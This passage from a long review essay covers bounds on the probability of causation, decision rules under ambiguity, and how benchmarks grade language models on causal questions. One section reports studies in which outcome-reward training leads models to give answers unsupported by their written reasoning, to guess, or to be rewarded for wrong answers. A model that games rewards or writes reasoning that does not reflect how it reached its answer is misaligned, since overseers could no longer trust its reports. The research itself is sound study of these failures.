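Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 1,000 texts that experts had labelled as toxic or not. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of all the texts, including 79.5% of the toxic ones, and correctly passed 87.1% of the non-toxic ones. These figures put the toxic share between 0.497 and 0.707, and the true share was 0.65. Adding labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did not narrow the interval, because both were less accurate. Using only the number of models that flagged each text widened it to 0.348–0.731, because the count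 doesn't show whether a flag came from the best model or the worst.

All of this depends on experts who can recognise a toxic text. No expert can recognise the correct PN in the same way, so nobody can measure a panel's accuracy on it. If ten models agree that PN is 0.5, the most likely reason may be something they have in common. Chen and colleagues list shared training text, benchmarks and synthetic data as reasons to expect models to make the same errors.

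Designers could measure the panel's accuracy on invented patients whose response types they know. But a panel that does well on invented patients may do badly on real ones, and the designers couldn't find out.

Training on agreement carries a further risk. *TRUER* (2026) audited a method that rewards a model for giving the most frequent answer among its own attempts at a maths problem. In the last stretch of training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers. The researchers could count these errors only because the problems had an answer key.

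### The group and the patient

PN is a share of a group, but courts and patients ask about one person. If response types are fixed, the drug either made the difference for a particular patient or it didn't, so a PN of 0.5 can be correct for the treated patients who recovered as a group but not for any one of them. If 100 people sue over an injury and the PN for people like them is 0.6, a court that applies the standard consistently will compensate all 100, although 40 would have been injured anyway. The group's PN determines the answer for each member only when it is 0 or 1, as in the drug lawsuit.

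As with the ancestry groups in the vaccine example, further information about a patient can move the answer outside the group's interval. Suppose a blood marker divides the takers in the running example into two halves:

- With the marker, everyone recovers on the drug and 20% would have recovered without it.
- Without the marker, 40% recover on the drug and 80% would have recovered without it.

Averaging the two halves gives the 70% and 50% that we found for takers as a whole. PN is exactly 0.8 for patients with the marker, but a check against the whole group's bounds would reject that correct answer. For patients without the marker, PN is at most 0.5, but the same check would accept 0.7.

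The grader can fix this by computing the bounds for people who share whatever is known about the patient. Answering some questions requires new data. For Mr. B, the survivor who had stayed off the drug, Tian and Pearl say the right study would give the drug for a while to a random sample of people like him. That would replace the interval from 0.2% to 3.1% with one figure, but the figure would still be an average over everyone like Mr. B. If the drug can never prevent a death, his risk is 0.2%, the same as his own estimate.

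### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A wrong method can also give an answer inside the bounds. In the running example, the excess risk ratio falls inside them whether the model computes it from the trial (0.333) or from the records (0.571), although the data contradict the ratio's assumption of no confounding.

Graders that mark only the final answer have this weakness in other subjects too. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model misread two facing south poles in the picture as a north pole facing a south pole, concluded that the magnets attract, and still chose the correct option. A grader that checked only the option would have rewarded the answer despite the mistake.

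Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied how training on final answers affects the reasoning that models write before answering. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. To test whether the model relied on its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked whether the answer changed. To test whether the reasoning was complete, they gave it to another model with and without the question and checked whether that model reached the same answer both times.

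Reliance on the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and completeness fell on 17. By the end of training, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference on 18 tasks, which suggests the model had settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues also found two remedies: a short period of training on good worked examples beforehand, and an extra reward for reasoning that scored well on the two measures.

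Grading the reasoning itself is hard. Chang's method uses a judge without an answer key to check whether a model's conclusion follows from its own reasoning. This catches a model that reasons correctly and then gives in to the user, but Chang notes that it passes reasoning that is consistent and wrong. Other researchers train models to score each step of the reasoning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that such models give too much credit to plausible but incorrect steps, and that training on their scores steers a model towards flawed reasoning. It proposes a training method that reduces these errors but may reject more correct steps.

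A question about PN makes this easier, because each step is simple arithmetic that a program can check. The grader can ask for the share of takers who would have recovered without the drug (50%) and the smallest and largest number of takers the drug could have helped (10 and 25 points). Calculating the excess risk ratio doesn't produce these numbers. Correct steps show that the stated argument supports the answer, but given the results of Yu and colleagues, we can't assume that the model used that argument to reach it.

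### What the check does exclude

The membership score still rejects any answer that would be false in every population consistent with the data, which catches some common mistakes. The next table applies the score to five poor methods of answering a question about PN, first in the running example and then in the drug lawsuit, treating the lawsuit's figures as exact.

| Method | Running example (0.286 to 0.714) | Drug lawsuit (exactly 1) |
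|---|---|---|
| Report the average effect in the trial as PN | 0.2: fails | 0.002: fails |
| Excess risk ratio from the trial | 0.333: passes | 0.125: fails |
| Excess risk ratio from the records, or 0 if negative | 0.571: passes | 0: fails |
| Assume the drug caused every outcome that followed it | 1: fails | 1: passes |
| Always answer 0.5 | 0.5: passes | 0.5: fails |

On the lawsuit question, the excess risk ratio fails because its answer falls outside the bounds, but the crudest method in the table, which attributes every death among people who took the drug to the drug, passes. None of the five methods passes both questions, so a test made of questions with very different bounds can catch shortcuts that a single question would miss.

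## When is an interval enough to decide on?

In the running example, one model may output 25% for the share of patients the drug helps, and another 45%. Both lie within the PNS bounds of 0.2 to 0.5, so a membership check accepts both. Whether the difference matters depends on how someone will use the number.

### When the trial is enough

The trial shows that the share of patients the drug helps minus the share it harms is 0.2, and the drug harms between 0% and 30% of patients. If a doctor counts each patient helped as +1 and each patient harmed as −1, the average value of treating is 0.2 per patient, whatever the value of PNS. The doctor should therefore treat, and doesn't need the records or the bounds to decide.

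Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) give the general condition, which Li and Pearl call gain equality, in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. The trial is enough to decide whether to treat if the gains or losses from treatment for the helped and harmed types add up to the same total as those for the other two response types. With equal weights, the totals are 1 − 1 and 0 + 0. If the drug also has a side effect that lowers the value of treatment by 0.05 for every patient, both totals fall by 0.1. The condition still holds, and the value of treating is 0.15.

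The condition fails if harm weighs double, because 1 − 2 is not 0. The value of treating is now PNS minus twice the harmed share. The harmed share is PNS − 0.2, so

value of treating = PNS − 2(PNS − 0.2) = 0.4 − PNS.

This is 0.2 if the drug harms nobody and −0.1 if it harms 30%. A doctor who relied on the first model's answer of 25% would treat, and one who relied on the second model's 45% would not.

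### Maximin and minimax regret

Manski calls this "choice under ambiguity". The decision maker can list the situations that may be real but has no credible way to assign them probabilities. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every situation and better in some. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Treating dominates not treating when benefit and harm weigh equally. When harm weighs double, neither option dominates, and there are three well-known rules for choosing between them.

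- **Expected value.** The doctor assigns probabilities to the possible values of PNS after all, and treats if the average is below 0.4. Spreading belief evenly from 0.2 to 0.5 gives an average of 0.35, so the doctor treats.
- **Maximin.** The doctor compares the worst that each option could bring. Treating could bring −0.1 and not treating always brings 0, so the doctor does not treat.
- **Minimax regret.** The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option in the same situation. If PNS is 0.5, treating has a regret of 0.1. If PNS is 0.2, not treating has a regret of 0.2. The doctor picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is to treat.

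The first rule depends on a prior that more data of the same kind would never correct. The other two disagree only for a limited range of weights:

| Weight on harm | Value of treating | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Treat | Treat |
| 1.5 | 0.05 to 0.2 | Treat | Treat |
| 2 | −0.1 to 0.2 | Don't treat | Treat |
| 3 | −0.4 to 0.2 | Don't treat | Don't treat |

For a weight k, the worst case for treating is 0.5 − 0.3k. This is negative when k exceeds 1.67, and the possible loss exceeds 0.2 when k exceeds 2.33. Maximin and minimax regret lead to different decisions when k is between those two values.

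Manski prefers minimax regret because a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best choice whatever the truth is. Maximin looks hard to defend here, because at a weight of 1.7 someone following it would still withhold the drug, even though treating loses 0.01 at worst and gains 0.2 at best.

The records affect the decision even though they don't change the average effect. With the trial alone, PNS could be as high as 0.6, and the value of treating, with harm weighted double, would range from −0.2 to 0.2. Treating and not treating would then be tied under minimax regret. The records lower the upper bound on PNS to 0.5, which gives treating the smaller maximum regret.

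A doctor with one patient must either treat or not, but a health service can treat a share of its patients. If it treats a share f, its regret is 0.1f if the drug does as much harm as the data allow, and 0.2(1 − f) if the drug harms nobody. The larger regret is smallest at f = 2/3, where both are 0.067, compared with a maximum of 0.1 if it treats everyone. Manski shows that minimax regret always splits the population when neither option dominates. Some people object that similar patients should get the same treatment. He replies that each of them has the same chance of getting the drug, although he concedes that they end up with different treatments.

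He adds that a service that randomly chooses whom to treat is running a trial, so it can adjust the share it treats as results come in. This does not help when the uncertainty is about PNS, because further trials would not narrow its bounds.

These rules also give a decision to Hausman's client, who wanted one number and got a range, though they give no evidence that the drug works. From the records alone, the average effect is between −0.30 and 0.70. If the client only counts recoveries, both rules favor treatment. Maximin compares the lowest possible recovery rates, which are 35% with the drug and 15% without. Minimax regret compares the largest possible losses, which are 0.30 from treating and 0.70 from not treating. If the decision is for a whole population, minimax regret instead leads to treating 70% of it.

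An added assumption may settle the decision more firmly. Watson and Beckers treat recovery as partly random and assume that no patient's probability of recovery, with or without treatment, is too close to 0 or 1. By their formulas, if these probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%, PNS in the running example is between 0.27 and 0.43. If they all lie between 16% and 84%, the upper bound on PNS is just below 0.4, so treating is the better option even at double weight. The trial and the records are compatible with this assumption but cannot confirm it.

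### Should harm that nobody can observe count?

All of this assumes that harm deserves extra weight. Mueller and Pearl want a patient to see the chance of benefit and the chance of harm separately. Sarvet and Stensrud describe work by Eli Ben-Michael and others that goes further by expressing "first, do no harm" as a formula, in which sparing a patient whom the treatment would kill is worth more than saving a patient who would die without it.

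Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They would treat whenever the recovery rate is higher with treatment than without, given what the doctor knows about the patient. No other rule that uses the same information produces more recoveries. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug helps 49% of men and harms 21%. A doctor who weighted harm three times as much as benefit would withhold it, and 21% of the men would survive instead of 49%. In the running example, withholding the drug means 20 fewer recoveries per 100 patients.

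According to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case of Mueller and Pearl's in which harm gets no extra weight. On that reading, the two sides make different value judgments about harm. Giving harm extra weight does lead to fewer recoveries, but someone who does so has already accepted that loss in order to cause fewer deaths. A patient would find this tradeoff harder to accept than a doctor would, since a patient choosing between a 60% and a 40% chance of recovery has little reason to care which deaths the drug would have caused.

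Sarvet and Stensrud raise a second objection, which seems stronger for public policy. Nobody learns which response type a patient was, so nobody can check a policy against its results. A hospital that treated everyone in the running example could count the recoveries, but at double weight it would never find out whether it had gained 0.2 per patient or lost 0.1. They also point out that choosing between maximin, minimax regret and a prior is one more subjective decision, which someone who looks only at average outcomes doesn't have to make. They say they promote neither approach.

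*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* doesn't resolve the double-weight case, because its claim that the two approaches agree is about harm that the data show, and the data in the running example don't show any. They are consistent with harm of up to 30%, and the extra weight accounts for that possible harm.

*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) notes that with more than two treatments, ranking them by the harm they do to individuals can produce a circle. Suppose a third of patients do best on A, then B, then C. Another third do best on B, then C, then A, and the rest on C, then A, then B. Switching everyone from A to B makes two thirds of them worse off, and so does switching from B to C or from C to A. Ranking treatments by average outcome cannot produce such a circle.

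Dawid and Senn also doubt that the numbers carry over from trials to patients. In the TARGET study of osteoarthritis drugs, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed markedly at the start, and even those on lumiracoxib had different results. Dawid and Senn think the direction of an average effect transfers more safely than its size. The running example supports their view. If the untreated recovery rate were 45% instead of 40%, treating would still be the clear choice at equal weights. At double weight, the value of treating would range from −0.15 to 0.15, and minimax regret would no longer favour it.

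### Choosing whom to treat

When a treatment is scarce, someone has to choose who gets it, which Li and Pearl call unit selection. Dawid and Senn would rank people by average effect. Li and Pearl value each response type separately and, when the data give only an interval, suggest using its midpoint. When the only options are to treat or not, the midpoint gives the same answer as minimax regret. In the running example at double weight, the midpoint is 0.05, so the drug is worth giving.

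Mueller and colleagues argue that bounds may reverse the usual priority. In their vaccine example, the older group gains more on average, but the younger group's PNS is at least as high. The reversal holds only if the health service counts the people the vaccine saves and ignores those it kills. Subtracting the average gain from PNS gives the share the vaccine would kill, which is 0% to 20% of the older group and 30% to 45% of the younger. If harm weighs at least as much as benefit, the older group comes first at every value inside the bounds, so the intervals are enough to decide on even though they are wide.

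### The courtroom threshold

A civil court has a threshold instead of a weight, since the "more probable than not" standard requires a PN above one half. Without confounding, requiring a relative risk (RR) above 2 is conservative, because it treats the lowest possible PN, 1 − 1/RR, as the actual one. Suppose 3 in 1,000 exposed people fall ill, against 2 in 1,000 unexposed people. The relative risk is 1.5, so PN is at least one third. But the exposure might also protect the 2 who would have fallen ill without it, in which case it caused all 3 illnesses and PN is 1. A court that insists on a relative risk above 2 would dismiss claims like these, some of which deserve to succeed. It would also dismiss Mr. A's claim, because the relative risk in the trial was only 1.14, even though PN was 1.

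If the outcome in the running example is an injury, PN lies between 0.286 and 0.714. Suppose 100 people with the same evidence sue. If the court finds for all of them, between 29 and 71 will receive compensation for injuries they would have had anyway. If it finds against all of them, between 29 and 71 will go without compensation they deserve. Both rulings have the same worst case and the same maximum regret, so neither maximin nor minimax regret can choose between them. The burden of proof decides the case instead. Because the interval includes values on both sides of one half, a claimant who has to show that PN is above one half loses, as would a defendant who had to show the opposite.

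Sarvet and Stensrud describe a stricter test in American malpractice law. On one interpretation, a doctor is liable only if it was possible to determine, at the time of treatment, that the patient would not have been harmed "but for" the doctor's actions. If "determine" means to know with certainty, even a PN of 0.714 does not meet the test. The timing also matters, because the probability that the drug would kill a patient like those in the study was at most 1.6% before Mr. A took it, but the probability that it had killed him was 100% once he had chosen it and died.

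### Marking the decision

A grader can grade a recommended decision instead of a probability when one option is best at every value inside the bounds. In the running example with equal weights, the right answer is "treat", whichever PNS value the model used. This grade still depends on the value judgement that harming a patient is exactly as bad as failing to help one. Dawid and Senn would accept that judgement, but Ben-Michael and his colleagues would not.

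When neither option dominates, the question has to state the weight on harm, the rule for choosing under ambiguity, and whether treating only some of the patients is possible. With a weight of two on harm, "treat", "don't treat" and "treat two thirds" are each correct under different instructions. If the question leaves out the rule, the grader rewards answers that match its designer's attitude to risk. Training against a maximin grader would teach a model to withhold a drug whenever the data allow any net loss. Manski holds that society should decide what counts as welfare and researchers should establish what may be true. He adds that when no option dominates, we can call a choice reasonable but not optimal.

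A yes-or-no recommendation is also easier to guess than the three-way verdict on a threshold, so it is even more important to balance the correct answers across a test.

It seems better to ask for the largest weight on harm at which treating is still the best option throughout the bounds. This is 1 plus the ratio of the average effect to the largest share of patients the drug could harm, or 1 + 0.2/0.3 = 1.67 in the running example. A model needs the bounds to work out this figure, a program can check it exactly, and the designer does not have to choose a weight. In the example, the drug is worth taking for a patient who counts harm one and a half times as heavily as benefit, but the data do not settle the choice for one who counts it twice as heavily.

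## What have tests of language models graded so far?

Researchers who test language models on causal questions have mostly not graded whether the models compute bounds correctly, though a program could check this. Many invent a small world in which they know the exact answer to every question, and grade the model against those answers. Others collect a model's yes-or-no answers and calculate a probability of necessity (PN) from them. One recent team computes its own lower bounds on PN and the probability of sufficiency (PS), but does not ask the models for them.

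### Exact answers about invented worlds

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark by Zhijing Jin and others, consists of yes-or-no questions about situations described in ordinary language. A causal inference engine computed the correct answers from a diagram with known probabilities. The model has to recognise the kind of causal question, turn it into a formula and do the calculation, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

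Lu and colleagues, whose strict reward for exact probabilities was described in the first section, kept only the derivation and the calculation in their dataset, RLCausal. They trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters separately on association, intervention and counterfactual questions. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to train other copies to output the right answer directly, without written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers within 0.01 of the exact one when each model was tested on the type of question it had trained on.

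| Level of question | 3B: reinforcement / supervised | 7B: reinforcement / supervised | 32B: reinforcement / supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 26 / 36 | 57 / 40 | 78 / 48 |
| Intervention | 50 / 56 | 90 / 58 | 97 / 70 |
| Counterfactual | 7 / 11 | 14 / 15 | 16 / 18 |

Reinforcement learning helped the two larger models a lot on association and intervention questions. It didn't help the smallest model, which made so many mistakes when reasoning that it learned to skip the calculation and guess. Some of the gain comes from reasoning rather than training, since the 32B model with no extra training beat the 32B model trained with supervised learning on association and intervention questions when the prompt told it to reason first.

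On counterfactual questions, reinforcement learning didn't beat supervised training at any model size, and every model got fewer than one in five right. These figures leave out questions where, after rounding, the observation and the intervention made no measurable difference to the answer, which left only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual questions. On all 8,000, the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning scored 73%, which means it got about 79% of the excluded questions right and only 16% of the others. Scores on bounds could be inflated in the same way if a test includes many questions where a wrong method happens to give the right interval.

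An exact counterfactual calculation starts by inferring the hidden factors from what happened, then changes the cause and recalculates the outcome with the same hidden factors. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the inference step means working out which response types the patient could be. Lu and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and found no attempt at this step, before or after training. Explaining the method in the prompt made little difference.

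### The sentence that makes the answer exact

In their counterfactual questions, Lu and colleagues state that each variable has a separate, independent hidden factor for every combination of values its causes can take. This is the separate-luck rule that Beckers defends. Their other questions don't need it, but without it the probabilities in a counterfactual question would generally not determine an answer.

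In the earlier example, where every patient has a 0.6 chance of recovery with the drug and a 0.4 chance without it, the sentence would fix PN at 0.6, while other rules allow any value from 0.333 to 1. A single sentence can therefore determine whether a question has one right answer or an interval, and a model that ignores the sentence will treat both versions alike. Lu and colleagues never ask for PN itself, because their questions condition on one observed variable and PN requires two, the treatment and the outcome.

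In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) propose training on invented worlds because causal questions about the real world come with few right answers to learn from. They have language models write causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time, so that running a program answers any causal question about it.

Building the programs step by step worked better than writing them in one go. When Qwen2.5-7B had to turn a written stroke severity scale into a program, it succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts step by step and 20 of 100 in one go. The figures were 84 against 69 on one small medical network and 74 against 51 on another. For most kinds of question, Astorga and colleagues also require the model to predict all the variables, because it could guess a single one by luck. They report that training on these programs improves causal reasoning on unfamiliar medical content,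 and that the trained models outperform larger untrained ones from the same family.

Bounds are another way around the shortage of right answers, because a grader can compute them from real data. Training a model only on complete programs leaves out questions where the information is insufficient for an exact answer. The model might learn that every counterfactual question has an exact answer, although the published results don't test this.

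### Probabilities of causation as a measure of reasoning

In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) used PN and PS to measure how well models reason. In their simplest problem, the cause is divisibility by 3 and the outcome is divisibility by 6. For every number from 1 to 400, they asked the model whether the number is divisible by 6, and then what the answer would be if its divisibility by 3 were different. They treated the plain answers as records and the hypothetical answers as data from a trial, and put both into Tian and Pearl's formulas for PN and PS under monotonicity.

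González and Nori tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on a problem about divisibility by 6 and two harder ones, about sums of three integers and about sharing sweets at a party. In the divisibility problem, the true probability of necessity (PN) is 1, since a number divisible by 6 would not be if it weren't divisible by 3. The true probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.50, because about half of the numbers that aren't divisible by 3 are even. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 and 0.505, the only case in which the estimates matched both true values. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the plain divisibility questions almost perfectly but got more than a quarter of the hypothetical ones wrong.

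A few wrong answers can change the estimated PN a lot. When González and Nori randomly altered 5% of the correct hypothetical answers, PN fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. When they altered 20%, they got negative estimates. This happens because the formula divides by the share of numbers divisible by 6, which is only 0.165. If 5% of the answers about numbers "not divisible by 3" change from no to yes, the estimated PN is (0.165 − 0.05) / 0.165 = 0.70. If 20% change, it is −0.21.

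If the point formula gives a negative value, the altered answers contradict monotonicity and the formula doesn't apply. Tian and Pearl's bounds, which don't assume monotonicity, would give 0.70 to 1 in the 5% case and 0 to 0.80 in the 20% case. The true value lies inside the first interval but outside the second, because at 20% the altered answers no longer describe the real problem.

In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu, González, Nori and colleagues (2024) found another weakness. A model can get PN right for a whole set of cases while getting individual cases wrong, as long as the errors cancel. For example, it might claim that the cause was necessary in ten cases where it wasn't, and deny it in ten cases where it was. Their alternative, the necessity inconsistency rate, is the share of cases in which the model's answers imply the wrong verdict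 on necessity. The possible verdicts are that the cause was necessary, that it wasn't, or that the question doesn't arise because the cause or the outcome was absent. A corresponding rate covers sufficiency.

The inconsistency rate works here because Hüyük and colleagues wrote the rules of every case. In one puzzle, Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both get enough sweets or if he gets at least ten himself, so the program can work out whether Dave would be happy if Anna weren't. A grader couldn't use the rate on patients, because computing it requires each patient's response type.

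Hüyük and colleagues trained Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, in several ways. One method, which they call causal consistency feedback, rewards the model for getting a factual question and the matching counterfactual question right together, so that it draws the correct conclusion about necessity or sufficiency. The table gives the trained models' average error rates on three applied problems, about breast cancer treatment, power line faults and school mathematics. Lower is better, and an untrained model scores 1.00.

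| What the model is tested on | Supervised, factual questions only | Supervised, factual and counterfactual | Causal consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause and effect it trained on | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.35 | 1.17 | 2.04 |
| Same effect, new cause | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A's effect on C, after training on A→B and B→C | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| B's effect on C, after training on A→B and A→C | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
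| A's effect on B, after training on A→C and B→C | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Including counterfactual questions in training usually helped. But when the cause stayed the same and the effect was new, all three methods in the table made the model worse than it was without training, and causal consistency feedback doubled its errors. Ordinary supervised training on both factual and counterfactual questions did better than consistency feedback in four of the six settings, so the added complexity of consistency feedback seems hard to justify on this evidence. Hüyük and colleagues tested on new causal relationships because a model can do well on the ones it trained on by imitation. Anyone who trains models on bounds would need to do the same, for instance by training on the probability of necessity (PN) and testing on the probability of sufficiency (PS).

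### The same questions with a twist

The puzzles in these two studies were written by hand. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *RE-IMAGINE*. They convert an existing test question into a short program, change the program, and have GPT-4o describe the change in words. They run the altered program to get the new answer. When they checked 50 altered mathematics questions of each type by hand, up to 6.7% were faulty.

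Most models answered about 95% of the original school mathematics questions correctly. Nearly all scored around 10 points lower when only the numbers changed, which suggests they had partly memorised the originals. Their scores fell further when the question ended with an assumption that contradicted an earlier statement. Models were less accurate on three-step questions of this kind than on seven-step originals, so the added length can't explain the drop. Accuracy on CLadder fell by about 20% when Xu and colleagues added such assumptions.

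Inconsistency rates for necessity and sufficiency were also measured on 50 of the mathematics questions. OpenAI's o1 was the most consistent model, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 8B versions of Llama were among the least consistent. Fifty questions is a small sample, and newer models may do much better than any of those tested.

### Lower bounds, calculated by the testers

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) applies bounds to AI systems, but as a diagnostic tool. It tests 12 leading models that handle images and video as well as text. Its benchmark, CADET, breaks ten complex tasks into 46 smaller ones, with more than 33,000 questions. For each smaller task, the testers can give the model the correct answer, a wrong answer or no help, and then see whether it solves the complete task.

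Two of their scores are versions of PN and PS, with the correct hint as the treatment and solving the complete task as the outcome. Hu and colleagues don't assume monotonicity, because the effects of hints don't always run in the expected direction. Wrong hints improved performance on reasoning tasks in 10 of the 12 models. The testers therefore report lower bounds. The one for PS is

(success with the hint − success without it) / (1 − success without it).

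In one example, a single correct hint raised accuracy on the complete task from 0.27 to 0.65. The lower bound on the probability of sufficiency (PS) is therefore 0.38 / 0.73 = 0.52, meaning that at least 52% of the attempts that failed without the hint would have succeeded with it. Tian and Pearl's formula for the case without confounding also gives an upper bound, 0.65 / 0.73 = 0.89. The score includes only the lower bound, so readers may mistake it for an estimate of PS.

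Unlike doctors, testers of AI systems can put the same question to the same model with and without the hint and see both outcomes. If the model always answers the same prompt the same way, counting the questions that go from wrong to right gives PS exactly, and no bounds are needed. If it picks its answers partly at random, the earlier problem of how to link two random draws returns.

CADET's hints also help locate a model's errors. On reasoning tasks, the models scored 0.41 unaided and 0.72 when given the correct answers to all the earlier steps, so more than half of their apparent reasoning errors came from misreading an image or another earlier mistake. On tasks about space or time, 72% to 75% of the errors remained even with those answers. The same method could distinguish a model that doesn't know how to bound PN from one that knows how but miscalculates.

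### Would a model compute the bounds?

None of these researchers asked a model for Tian and Pearl's bounds or Manski's. A model also couldn't earn credit on CLadder or RLCausal by replying that the data don't determine the answer, because every question has one right answer by design. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how models' answers compare with such bounds.

Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for language models. The 32B model in RLCausal got 97% of the intervention questions right to within 0.01, including 86% of the hardest group. Those hardest questions require more calculation than the running example, where finding the bounds on PN takes a few subtractions and two divisions.

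Recognising the kind of question looks harder. One error Lu and colleagues describe is treating a counterfactual question as an intervention or association question. In the running example, a model that made this mistake about PN would report how often untreated people fail to recover, which is 0.6 in the trial and 0.7 in the records. Both values lie inside the bounds, so either would pass under the membership score.

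Training on exact answers may also make the problem worse. Under the reward that Lu and colleagues use, a correct interval would score no higher than a wrong guess, so this training encourages a model to give a number every time. Most of the models in these experiments are also old now. Current models may well know Tian and Pearl's formulas, but they could still fail to notice, without a prompt, that a question calls for them.

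### The smallest useful experiment

Testing this directly would take little compute and no training. A program would generate 200 artificial populations by drawing the eight shares of the linear programme at random, then print the figures that a trial and a set of records would give for each. It would keep only populations whose figures pass the test for monotonicity, so that one version of the question can include the assumption that the drug never harms anyone. The model would then answer five separate questions about each population.

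| Version | What the model gets | Correct answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Trial and records, and the question "What is PN?" | 0.286 to 0.714 |
| Bounds requested | The same data, and a request for the lowest and highest possible PN | 0.286 to 0.714 |
| Formula supplied | The same request, with Tian and Pearl's formulas | 0.286 to 0.714 |
| Assumption added | The open question, plus "the drug never harms anyone" | 0.286 |
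| Trial removed | Records only, and the question "What is the average effect?" | −0.30 to 0.70 |

The endpoint score would apply to every answer, with an allowance for rounding. If a model does much worse on the open version than on the version that asks for bounds, it can calculate them but doesn't notice that they are needed. If it improves only when given the formulas, it couldn't derive them. Any errors it still makes with the formulas are probably arithmetic. Adding the assumption tests whether a model has learned to answer every question with an interval, and removing the trial tests whether it can find Manski's interval.

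With 200 populations, the margin of error on each percentage is at most about seven points, which is small enough to detect a large gap between versions. The test has only 1,000 questions per model.

The test should use new figures, since models may have memorised famous examples such as Mr. A's lawsuit, and RE-IMAGINE shows how much changing the numbers can matter. The prompt should define PN in words, or the test would partly measure familiarity with the abbreviation. The open version should also ask for everything the data allow one to conclude, because a single best estimate might be a reasonable answer to "What is PN?" alone. Conditional answers such as "0.286 if the drug never harms anyone" need a separate category.

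The populations should also be chosen so that different methods give different answers. In the running example, a model that answers 0.5 may have taken the midpoint of the bounds or assumed that recovery with and without the drug are independent among takers. The two methods agree only because half of the takers would have recovered without the drug. If 60% would have recovered without it, the midpoint would be 0.36 and independence would give 0.40.

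A follow-up could test whether training on exact answers harms a model. Researchers could give the five versions to a model before and after training it on RLCausal, then ask it RLCausal's own counterfactual questions without the sentence about independent factors. If the trained model gave the same exact probability with and without that sentence, it would have learned to assume independence even when the question doesn't state it.
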